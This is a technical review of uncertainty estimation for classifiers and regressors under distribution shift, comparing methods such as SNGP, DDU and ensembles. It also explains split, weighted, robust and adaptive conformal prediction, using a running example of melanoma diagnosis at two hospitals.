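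Two features of the tests may have put DDU at a disadvantage. They used only its density, although DDU also reports softmax entropy. A user could rank errors by the entropy instead, but then the density would contribute nothing to finding errors. The researchers also had to devise their own way of applying DDU to single pixels, and another adaptation might have done better in the driving tests. That doesn't explain the poor results on CIFAR, where DDU needed no adaptation.

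SNGP did much better. Postels and colleagues conclude that it was the only deterministic method to beat softmax entropy consistently, and they link this to its being the only one that derives its uncertainty from its predictions. Their own figures for CARLA don't quite support "consistently", because SNGP scored 0.853 there and softmax entropy 0.854, though a difference this small means little.

The paper's second measure of error ranking tracks how accuracy changes as less certain predictions are added to the most certain ones. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for the best possible order. On this measure, plain softmax entropy scored highest of the six methods in CARLA, at 0.818, compared with 0.813 for SNGP, 0.812 for the ensemble and −0.038 for DDU. So the advantage that the more elaborate methods had on corrupted photographs disappeared in CARLA, the test that most resembled a real change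 of conditions.

Training problems kept some methods out of the comparison. DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100, where its class centres became too noisy with only a few hundred images per class, and it also failed on segmentation. PostNet trained stably only when its representation had at most about ten numbers, which already lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 (52%, against 61% for the ordinary network).

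### Whether preserving distances helps

If distance preservation makes these methods reliable, a stronger constraint should improve their uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues tested this by training networks on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths, then rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees. For DUQ, error ranking got worse as the gradient penalty got stronger, with a correlation of −0.83. The correlations for SNGP (0.58) and DDU (−0.30) were weaker, and their signs are hard to interpret because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint in these two methods. Only MIR, which has no distance constraint, clearly benefited from stronger regularisation (0.76).

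Charpentier and colleagues tested DUE and NatPN, the posterior network with a single flow, and found that the uncertainty estimates of deterministic methods depend heavily on the choice of encoder and how it is trained. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for different kinds of pretraining, which means training the encoder before adding the uncertainty head. A lower Brier score is better. Detection is the average ranking score against five unfamiliar datasets.

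| Pretraining | NatPN, Brier score | NatPN, detection | DUE, Brier score | DUE, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 85.8% | 47.4 | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.3 | 76.9% | 36.9 | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 23.7 | 89.1% | 28.1 | 90.2% |

Pretraining on ImageNet helped both methods, while pretraining on CIFAR-100 helped DUE but made NatPN worse. With ImageNet pretraining, replacing a small residual network with a more recent encoder design cut NatPN's Brier score from 33.7 to 17.1 and DUE's from 36.6 to 21.1. Changing the kernel in DUE or the default prediction in NatPN made little difference.

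These improvements don't resolve the criticism about error ranking. The Brier scores come from familiar images, and they fall partly because the better networks make fewer mistakes. NatPN's accuracy rose from 80% to 88% with the change of encoder. A method can improve on both measures in the table even if its uncertainty estimates are no better at separating errors from correct predictions on shifted data.

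The two papers largely agree on distance constraints. Charpentier and colleagues found that bi-Lipschitz constraints improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The constraints also lower accuracy on shifted data, which engineers add them to handle.

Results for DDU suggest other ways to avoid feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measured density in an intermediate layer of an ordinary network instead of the last one. This separated digits from pictures of clothing as well as spectral normalization did. It also worked in an older type of network without residual connections, whose last layer mixed the two kinds of image. The likely reason is that earlier layers haven't yet discarded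 information the classifier doesn't need. If so, good detection doesn't depend on the bi-Lipschitz property that motivated DDU, and proving that property would not explain DDU's results.

SNGP has also continued to do well at detection. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained networks to classify white blood cells or the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. SNGP assigned higher entropy than an ordinary network to images from other datasets. Neither result concerns error ranking, where DDU had failed.

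### Deliberate changes to the input

An adversary can target a method's weak points, unlike corruptions such as noise and rain. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, including posterior and evidential networks, by making small changes to images to alter the reported uncertainty. Under attack, the uncertainty no longer reliably separated right predictions from wrong ones, or familiar images from unfamiliar ones. It also didn't reliably reveal which images had been attacked. Training on attacked images helped only a little. Taking the median over many noisy copies of an image, to smooth out the effect of small changes, helped more, but it requires many passes through the network.

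These attacks show that small changes can make the uncertainty estimates unreliable, but they don't measure how often such changes occur by accident. A hospital that doesn't expect sabotage may care more about ordinary changes in equipment and patients.

### Calibration when hospitals, scanners and places change

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested such changes. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, each with a shift that occurs in practice. The shifts included a new scanner for mammograms, a different staining procedure for tissue slides, another hospital's chest X-rays, and wildlife cameras in new places. Several of them changed the label proportions as well as the images, so they weren't pure covariate shifts. The study compared many ways to calibrate a single network, including the distance-based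 temperature of Tomani and colleagues, but it didn't include SNGP or DDU.

That temperature had mostly reduced calibration error on corrupted images. Under the realistic shifts, it helped substantially with new mammography scanners, made little difference on several tasks, and increased the error on tissue slides when combined with some calibration methods. Distance from the training data evidently did not reliably predict how overconfident a network would be.

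Roschewitz and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the data on which they fitted an ordinary temperature. About one texture photograph for every ten familiar images was enough. Calibration under shift improved across the tasks, even though the textures had nothing to do with mammograms or wildlife, but calibration on familiar data often got worse.

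The textures may simply lower the network's confidence everywhere, which would explain this trade-off. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 0.90 at both hospitals, but is right 90% of the time at the first and 80% at the second. Lowering its confidence to 0.85 halves the gap at the second hospital, from 0.10 to 0.05, but creates a gap of 0.05 at the first. Applying the same correction at both hospitals can't remove both gaps, because the network would have to distinguish the photographs on which it is less accurate.

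Two training techniques that discourage certainty had a similar effect. Label smoothing replaces a label's probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularisation rewards predictions that spread their probability across classes. Used together without any later correction, they halved the calibration error under shift on two of the photograph datasets, but again often increased it on familiar images.

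Roschewitz and colleagues also fine-tuned large networks, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, that others had pretrained on huge image collections. These were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and a comparison of model sizes indicated that the pretraining was responsible. Ensembles of three networks improved calibration further, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks did best. But the texture photographs, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles worse, so even a correction that works on eight tasks may stop working when an engineer changes another part of the system.

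### Large pretrained encoders under cloud and noise

Pretraining doesn't always help in this way. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 fixed encoders on satellite and aerial images. Half came from geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on images of the Earth, and most of the others had learned from everyday photographs. For classification, the researchers trained only a linear last layer on top of each encoder. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels.

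On clean images, the geospatial and general-purpose models were both about 84% accurate, with a calibration error below 0.04. Average accuracy over the 16 encoders fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and to 15% at the fifth, where cloud covers the whole image. Nearly all the models became overconfident. The calibration error at the third level averaged 0.400 for the geospatial models and 0.241 for the general-purpose ones, so pretraining on the right kind of image made the confidence less reliable.

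Temperature scaling left this almost unchanged, with errors of 0.403 and 0.251 after scaling. Lehmann and colleagues fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, as a user without cloudy examples would have to. The confidence was already nearly right on clean images, so the temperature had little to correct.

In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, ensembles helped only in part, and for one geospatial model they increased the error under the heaviest cloud. This seems to contradict Roschewitz and colleagues, but their ensembles combined separately trained networks, often with different designs, while Lehmann and colleagues combined five linear layers on the same frozen encoder. If the encoder gives a cloudy forest nearly the same representation as a clear lake, all five layers receive the same misleading input and tend to agree.

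Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process had a larger effect. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lowering confidence on all images would produce the same pattern.

The result is also weak evidence about distance awareness, because this Gaussian process used a linear kernel. With such a kernel, the variance depends on the representation's length, not its distance from the training data. Doubling the length quadruples the variance, even in a direction with plenty of data. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a kernel whose value falls with distance, as SNGP's does, but it gave unstable results for several encoders. Charpentier and colleagues had found that deterministic methods generally do better if the encoder and the uncertainty head train together. The encoder was frozen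 here, so SNGP might do better than this test suggests.

#### Representations that barely move

Under clouds or noise, the geospatial encoders' representations changed less than those of the general-purpose encoders. Lehmann and colleagues measured how well each encoder preserved the arrangement of a set of images under corruption, on a scale where 1 means no change. The geospatial encoders averaged 0.82 and the general-purpose ones 0.61. Encoders with more stable representations tended to lose more calibration. The correlation between stability and calibration loss was positive for all 15 combinations of corruption and level, with a median of 0.39, but statistically significant in only six.

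This looks like feature collapse on a large scale, because the last layer can't become less confident if its input hardly changes. It supports the idea behind distance preservation, even though Postels and colleagues found no reliable benefit from enforcing it in their tests. But one geospatial encoder, Panopticon, also had a stable representation and was the least overconfident of all. The two groups of encoders differ in design, size and training images, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

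#### Abstaining on the least confident predictions

Under corruption, the confidence scores were also unreliable for deciding when to abstain. Leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but this gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew. For a few models, abstaining made the remaining predictions slightly less accurate. For about 10% of the test images, the representation changed a lot and the predicted label was wrong, but the confidence was still above 0.9. A doctor who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would miss these errors. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using changes in the representation as a separate warning, but they haven't tested whether this produces better-calibrated confidence.

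### Regression, where distance is easier to measure

When a method fails on images, the failure can come from the encoder or from using distance to estimate uncertainty. Tests on tabular physical measurements reduce this ambiguity because a Gaussian process can work directly on the inputs, without an encoder.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to give intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The paper tests them on familiar data, under a soft shift that overlaps with the training data, and under a hard shift to a new regime, such as concrete older than any in training. The table shows averages over the seven datasets. "Worst group" is the lowest coverage in any part of the data, and width is relative to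 the full range of the quantity predicted. NGBoost is a tree-based method that models only the noise in the outcome. The last method widens or narrows the Gaussian process's intervals to reach 95% on held-out familiar data.

| Method | Familiar | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
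| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Calibrated Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |

Among the 11 methods that always gave an interval, the two whose intervals widen with distance from the training data had the highest coverage under hard shift, but also the widest intervals. On a ship-engine dataset, a Gaussian process with the same type of kernel as SNGP's covered every test point, but its intervals were uninformative because they were twice as wide as the range of values in the data. With a kernel chosen on the training data, the width fell to 1.39 times the range and coverage fell to 80%.

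Distance awareness did not help when the test inputs resembled the training inputs. In one dataset, the model converts readings from a low-cost air sensor into carbon monoxide levels. It was trained on data up to the end of November and tested on data from December onward. Few winter readings fell outside the training range, but cold weather and the sensor's ageing had changed the carbon monoxide level that a given reading indicated. The two Gaussian process methods did worst here, with coverage of 71% to 72%, compared with 92% for the best method. As with the pathologists' stricter criterion, the relation between inputs and labels had changed, and a score based on the inputs does not reflect such a change.

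Under hard shift, the ensemble again ranked its errors usefully but was poorly calibrated. Its intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets, but they contained the true value only 60% of the time. An engineer could use the intervals to decide which prediction to check first, but not to set a safety margin.

Only one of the 12 methods could abstain. It reweights familiar data to resemble the new data and gives no interval if too few relevant examples remain. Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of the test points on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the new inputs lay outside the training range. Abstaining is right where nothing is known, but the intervals it did give weren't always reliable. For old concrete it gave intervals for only 3% of the test points, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

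### Conflicting evidence on SNGP

The three large comparisons by Roschewitz, Lehmann and Lawal and their colleagues don't include SNGP, so it must be judged on other evidence. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg write that it matches an ensemble's calibration and out-of-distribution detection with close to the compute of a single pass. In the tests by Postels and colleagues, it ranked errors worse than the ensemble on all four datasets, by margins from 0.002 on Cityscapes to 0.036 on CIFAR-100. These results are compatible because they concern different qualities, but the survey's rating isn't evidence that SNGP ranks errors well under shift.

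Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, reached a more favourable result with a different kind of test. They took real inputs from 13 datasets but generated the outcomes themselves from known families of functions. They could therefore compute which functions remained plausible after a given training sample, and how far a method's prediction was likely to be from the truth. For squared error,

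epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible true values + (prediction − their mean)²

Suppose the plausible values at some input have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, and the network predicts 13. Its epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the squared bias, or 4 + (13 − 10)² = 13. A method that estimates only the variance gives 4, less than a third of the total.

Of the 17 methods tested, SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct uncertainty. Most methods followed the variance more closely than the total. One of the three families of functions consisted of Gaussian processes, which could favour methods built on them, but the other two were decision trees and Bayesian neural networks. The results are evidence that SNGP's uncertainty estimates can measure what they are supposed to in regression on tabular data. They don't show how SNGP behaves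 on photographs, where the encoder determines which inputs count as close.

### Choosing a method before the shift

The recent studies give little support for the idea that the second hospital can find the best method for its purpose by comparing several on the data it has, when the shift is large. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by calibration error on clean images and again at the third level of cloud. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking by accuracy carried over somewhat better under cloud, with a correlation of 0.39, but not under sensor noise.

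Lawal and colleagues also tuned each setting within a method on familiar data and checked whether an improvement there predicted an improvement in the test. The correlation was 0.33 on new familiar data and 0.40 under the soft shift, but 0.04 under the hard shift. Validation on familiar data is therefore useful when the new inputs overlap with the old ones, but close to chance when they don't. For example, choosing the kernel on familiar data improved the calibrated Gaussian process's score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses, by 60% on a dataset about heating buildings, but made it 419% worse on the ship engines.

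## Coverage guarantees from calibration data and feedback

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the output of any trained model into a set of labels or an interval with guaranteed coverage. The guarantee comes from labelled examples used to measure the model's errors and doesn't depend on the network's design or training loss, so it also applies to deterministic uncertainty methods. If the data shifts after deployment, those examples may no longer represent it. Several extensions are designed to correct for this, using either an assumption about the shift or new labels.

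### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. Suppose the first hospital has 99 such photographs and wants prediction sets that contain the true label 90% of the time:

1. Choose a score that is higher when a label fits a photograph worse, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives the label.
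2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the 99 photographs.
3. Take the 90th smallest of these scores as the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.6, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.4. A photograph with a melanoma probability of 0.05 gets the set {benign}, and one with 0.45 gets both labels.

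With *n* calibration examples and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. For *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90. At the same error rate, with fewer than nine examples, *k* would exceed *n*, and the prediction set would have to contain every label.

The proof assumes that the 99 calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the score of the new photograph's true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label if that score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties between scores can only increase it.

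This 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new photographs. With 99 examples, the coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a stronger guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Under this guarantee, the hospital has a probability of at least 95%, say, of drawing a calibration set that gives coverage of at least 90%. With 99 examples, the hospital must use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, because a threshold with a true error rate of 10% would miss four or fewer of the 99 labels only 2.5% of the time, but five or fewer about 6% of the time, which is over the 5% limit.

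### What the uncertainty score contributes

The proof works for any score. Even if the scores were random numbers, the sets would have 90% coverage, but with ten classes they would contain nine labels on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) lists distances and softmax probabilities among the common choices of score, so DUQ's distance to a class centre or SNGP's probabilities could serve as one.

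When a network predicts a quantity, an uncertainty estimate *u*(*x*) can scale the width of the interval. The score is the size of the error divided by *u*(*x*), and the interval is the prediction plus or minus the threshold times *u*(*x*). Suppose half the inputs are easy, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, and half are hard, with errors spread evenly between −10 and 10. The correct estimate is 1 for easy inputs and 10 for hard ones, and the reversed estimate swaps these values. The table shows the results for a 90% coverage target and a large calibration set.

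| Uncertainty estimate | Width, easy | Width, hard | Average width | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all inputs | 16 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Correct | 1.8 | 18 | 9.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Reversed | 160 | 16 | 88 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The intervals from the reversed estimate are nearly nine times as wide as those from the correct one, but the overall coverage is the same. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) points out that sets of a fixed size often understate the uncertainty of hard inputs and overstate that of easy ones, as the first row illustrates. *Position* (2026) recommends comparing uncertainty methods by the size of their conformal sets at equal coverage, because a method that is confident in wrong answers needs larger sets to reach that coverage.

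An SNGP variance or a DDU density could therefore make the prediction sets more useful, but it would not strengthen the coverage guarantee, which is the same for an ordinary softmax network calibrated on the same 99 photographs. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat conformal prediction as a complement to such methods. A distance-aware score also does not preserve coverage under distribution shift, as Lawal and colleagues found in their engineering tests of the calibrated Gaussian process.

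### Coverage for each patient or group

A patient would want 90% coverage for photographs like their own, rather than on average over all photographs. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can guarantee this for every distribution and still give informative prediction sets, even without distribution shift.

The reason is the two-worlds argument, applied to photographs so similar to any given one that none of them is likely to be among the calibration examples. The hospital almost certainly gets the same calibration data whether these lesions are all melanomas or all benign, so the method produces the same set in both worlds. To have 90% coverage in both, the set must include "melanoma" and "benign" each at least 90% of the time, apart from a negligible difference. It therefore contains at least 1.8 labels on average. If the method predicts a number instead of a label,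 the expected length of its interval is infinite.

Barber and colleagues (2021) examined a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the patients. The hospital can meet it by raising overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the errors then fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 0.5/5, or 10%. Raising coverage this much usually produces very large sets, but Barber and colleagues showed that no method valid for all distributions can do much better.

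A more practical option is to define the groups in advance, for example by age and body site, and calibrate separately in each. The proof then applies to each group, and the guarantee still holds if the groups' proportions change, as it did for calibration with sharp and blurred photographs. Each group needs at least nine examples for a 90% target, and many more for a stable threshold. If there are no calibration examples of nail lesions, the prediction sets for nail lesions have to contain both labels.

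### Reweighting for a covariate shift

If the inputs change in a known way, the hospital can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the weight *w*(*x*), which is how many times as common an input is in use as in calibration. Each calibration example *i* then gets the share

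*w*(*x*ᵢ) / [*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*)]

where *x* is the new input. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of the calibration examples at or below it add up to 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, each share is 1/(*n* + 1) and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction. With the correct weights, coverage is at least 1 − α under covariate shift, provided that every kind of input in use can also occur in calibration.

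Sometimes the weights are easy to find. Suppose the two hospitals differ only in their share of patients over 70, which is 20% at the first and 50% at the second, and photographs of patients in the same age group are alike at both. The weight is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger ones. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which one hospital sends another only the proportion of its patients with a certain characteristic.

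The method was tested on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a 90% coverage target and an artificial covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the values without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and using weights estimated from unlabelled data gave 91.0%. The case was favourable because the inputs had only five dimensions and one of the two estimation methods assumed exactly the right form for the weights.

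#### When calibration examples are missing

The method also gives the new input a share, *w*(*x*) divided by the same total, and treats its score as infinite. If this share exceeds α, no finite threshold is high enough and the set contains every label. Suppose a new photograph has a weight of 20 and the weights of the 99 calibration examples add up to 99. Its share is 20/119, or 17%, so its set contains both labels. As the weight grows, the share approaches 100% and the sets become uninformative, which agrees with the two-worlds argument. For nail lesions, the weight is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

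The sets can be too small if the estimated weights are wrong. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. In about 2% of cases, one of their classifiers gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight. They limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical problems, but such a limit can produce an ordinary-looking interval where there should be a warning that there are no relevant examples. Feature collapse can have the same effect if a hospital estimates the weights from a network's representations, because a nail lesion with the same representation as an ordinary mole gets an ordinary weight.

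#### Guarantees for a particular calibration set

Park and colleagues extend the PAC guarantee to covariate shift by rejection sampling. They keep each calibration example with probability *w*(*x*)/*b*, where *b* is at least as large as every weight. The remaining examples follow the distribution of the new data, so the PAC method applies to them unchanged. On average, *m*/*b* of *m* examples remain. With *b* = 20, the hospital would need about 2,000 labelled photographs to keep 100.

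When the weights are unknown, Park and colleagues assume that each one lies within an interval and choose a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights within the intervals. They obtain the intervals by assuming that the input distributions are smooth. On nine shifts built from two image collections, their sets met the PAC requirement, whereas existing methods, including that of Tibshirani and colleagues, didn't always meet it. Missing the PAC target doesn't contradict Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only average coverage.

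Later work makes different assumptions about the weights. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) estimates them and corrects for the estimation error, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) handles changes in label proportions, which is simpler because each label has only one weight.

A calibration set can remain useful even when some weights are large. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Bounds based on the largest weight treat the calibration set as if it were about 21 times smaller. However, the set loses less than a quarter of its effective size under a common rule of thumb, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. The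 paper's PAC method caps the largest weights while preserving the guarantee, and the paper works out when this produces narrower prediction sets than rejection sampling.

### One predictor for many populations

Reweighting prepares a model for one new population at a time, but with multicalibration a hospital can prepare for many before knowing which one it will treat. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies within every group, up to a small error. The groups can overlap, for example patients over 70, patients with dark skin, and patients in both groups.

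Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Adaptability*, showed why this helps with new populations. Let *s* be the stated probability of melanoma and *y* the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Under covariate shift,

average of (*y* − *s*) in use = average of *w* · (*y* − *s*) in training

If the right side is at most 0.01 in absolute value for every weight function in a collection, the average prediction is within 0.01 of the true melanoma rate in every population whose weights are in that collection. A change in the proportions of fixed groups is a simple case. Kim and colleagues proved that one multicalibrated predictor can estimate averages for many new populations nearly as well as a method that reweights the data for each one.

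The same identity works for coverage if we replace *y* − *s* with 0.9 minus an indicator that is 1 when the prediction set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. If the weighted average of this difference is at most 0.01 in training, the coverage in use is at least 89%.

The hospital doesn't need to know the weights, but they have to belong to the collection, and the shift has to be a covariate shift. A larger collection covers more populations but requires more labelled data. The collection can't include a shift towards nail lesions if the training data contain none, because no finite weight can produce them. The guarantee still holds only on average over the new population, or over the groups in the collection, not for each photograph.

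### Bounds for a limited shift

Other guarantees limit the size of the shift and allow any change in inputs or labels within that limit. The simplest uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. As *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) states, if this distance is at most ρ,

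coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − ρ

Suppose melanomas make up 5% of the photographs at the first hospital and 20% at the second, and each class looks the same at both. The distance between the two distributions is then at most 0.15, so sets with a 90% guarantee at the first hospital have at least 75% coverage at the second. Coverage can fall by the full 15 points. For example, a program that answers "benign" for every photograph has 95% coverage at the first hospital and 80% at the second.

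Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that also covers gradual drift. They give each calibration example a fixed weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and show that

loss of coverage ≤ ∑ *w*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ / (1 + ∑ *w*ᵢ)

where *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of data and the same sequence with example *i* and the new example swapped. If the examples are independent, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two examples.

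Suppose each distribution is at most 0.001 away from the one before it. With 99 equally weighted examples, the bound on the loss of coverage is 9.9 percentage points. If each example has 95% of the weight of the next one, so that recent examples count most, the bound falls to 3.7 points. But if each example has only 90% of the weight of the next, the calibration examples have so little total weight that, at a 90% target, the prediction set contains every label.

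Weights of this kind don't help with a sudden move to a second hospital, because the calibration examples all come from the first and are equally far from the new data. The distance may also be too large for the bound to be useful. If the new camera gives every photograph a slight tint, the two sets of photographs don't overlap and their total variation distance is 1, even if the classifier ignores the tint. Barber and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that compares only the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the often much smaller Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference in the share of scores below any one value. But the scores depend on the true labels, so the hospital can't measure either distance between scores without labels from the new population.

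#### Protection against the worst shift

Instead of accepting a loss of coverage, the hospital can enlarge the sets in advance. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, construct sets that keep their coverage under every shift up to a chosen size. They measure size with a family of formulas called f-divergences. In one of these, the size of a shift is half the average of (*w* − 1)² over the familiar data, where *w* is now the weight of an input together with its label. If a threshold covers a share β of the familiar labels, then under any shift of size ρ or less,

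coverage in use ≥ β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

The hospital chooses β so that the right side equals its target. For 90% coverage in use, β must be about 93.5% if ρ = 0.01, 97.3% if ρ = 0.1 and 99.5% if ρ = 1. For the rise in melanomas from 5% to 20%, ρ is at most 0.24, so a β of about 98.5% is enough. With a finite calibration set, coverage can be slightly lower unless the hospital applies a small correction, which Cauchois and colleagues also provide.

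The theorem depends on ρ, which nobody knows before the shift. Cauchois and colleagues propose to find parts of the familiar data where coverage is poor and choose ρ large enough to ensure adequate coverage there. They call this well-motivated but "still heuristic". The approach assumes that future data will differ from the present data no more than parts of the present data differ from the whole. Nail lesions are a counterexample, since no part of the first hospital's data resembles them.

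Protection against every shift of a given size can also be unnecessarily cautious. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) protects against changes in the inputs separately from changes in how labels depend on them. This gives smaller prediction sets, because the hospital can use unlabelled photographs to learn how the inputs have changed and needs worst-case protection only against changes in how labels depend on them.

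*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the unlabelled photographs differently. It has the classifier label them and calibrates on these pseudo-labels, which are chosen more randomly where the classifier is uncertain. In experiments on digits and small photographs, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The paper's lower bounds on coverage depend on the classifier's loss on familiar data and on how far the features of each class move. The hospital would have to assume a limit on that movement, because it can't measure the movement without true labels.

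### Feedback from the second hospital

Labels from the second hospital make most of these assumptions unnecessary. If the hospital biopsies 99 randomly chosen lesions, it can apply ordinary split conformal prediction to them. The proof requires these 99 examples and the next one to be exchangeable, but they can differ from the training data by any amount, so the guarantee holds even if the diagnostic criteria have changed. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, object that such data are often unavailable when a model goes into use. The guarantee also lapses if conditions change again.

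For conditions that keep changing, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the sets after every prediction. Their method uses a working error level α*ₜ* to choose the threshold at step *t*. Once the true label is known, it computes

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ · (α − err*ₜ*)

where err*ₜ* is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which tends to make the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. When the working level is below 0, the set contains every label, and when it is above 1, the set is empty.

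The guarantee follows from these two limits. Below 0 the set can't miss, so the level has to rise again, and above 1 the set always misses, so the level has to fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After *T* steps, the total change in the level is γ times the sum of all the differences α − err*ₜ*. Dividing by *T*γ gives

|observed error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ)

Starting at α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.905/5 = 0.181 after 1,000 steps and 0.0181 after 10,000, so the number of misses is never more than 181 away from the target. After 1,000 photographs, the target is 100 misses and the guarantee allows anything from 0 to 281, so it means little early on. After 10,000, the target is 1,000 and the guarantee allows between 819 and 1,181.

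This result holds however the data arise, even if an adversary chooses them. It doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because that argument applies only when the method receives no labels from the second hospital. But the result guarantees only average coverage over time. If nail lesions make up 10% of the photographs, a method that misses all of them and nothing else meets the target exactly. A method can also meet the target by alternating between empty sets and sets that contain every label, regardless of how good the network is.

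Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of stock prices. They showed results for four of 12 stocks, choosing those four because a fixed error level clearly failed on them. With the updates, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance. With a fixed level, coverage at times fell well below 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods and a method that adjusts automatically to how fast the distribution changes.

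#### The cost of correcting for chance

Constant updates have a drawback when nothing is changing. Suppose a forecaster has exactly a 10% chance of missing each label. After a million predictions, its number of misses would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300 by chance. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 keeps the difference to at most 181, so it has to make some sets too large or too small to offset earlier chance variation in the number of misses.

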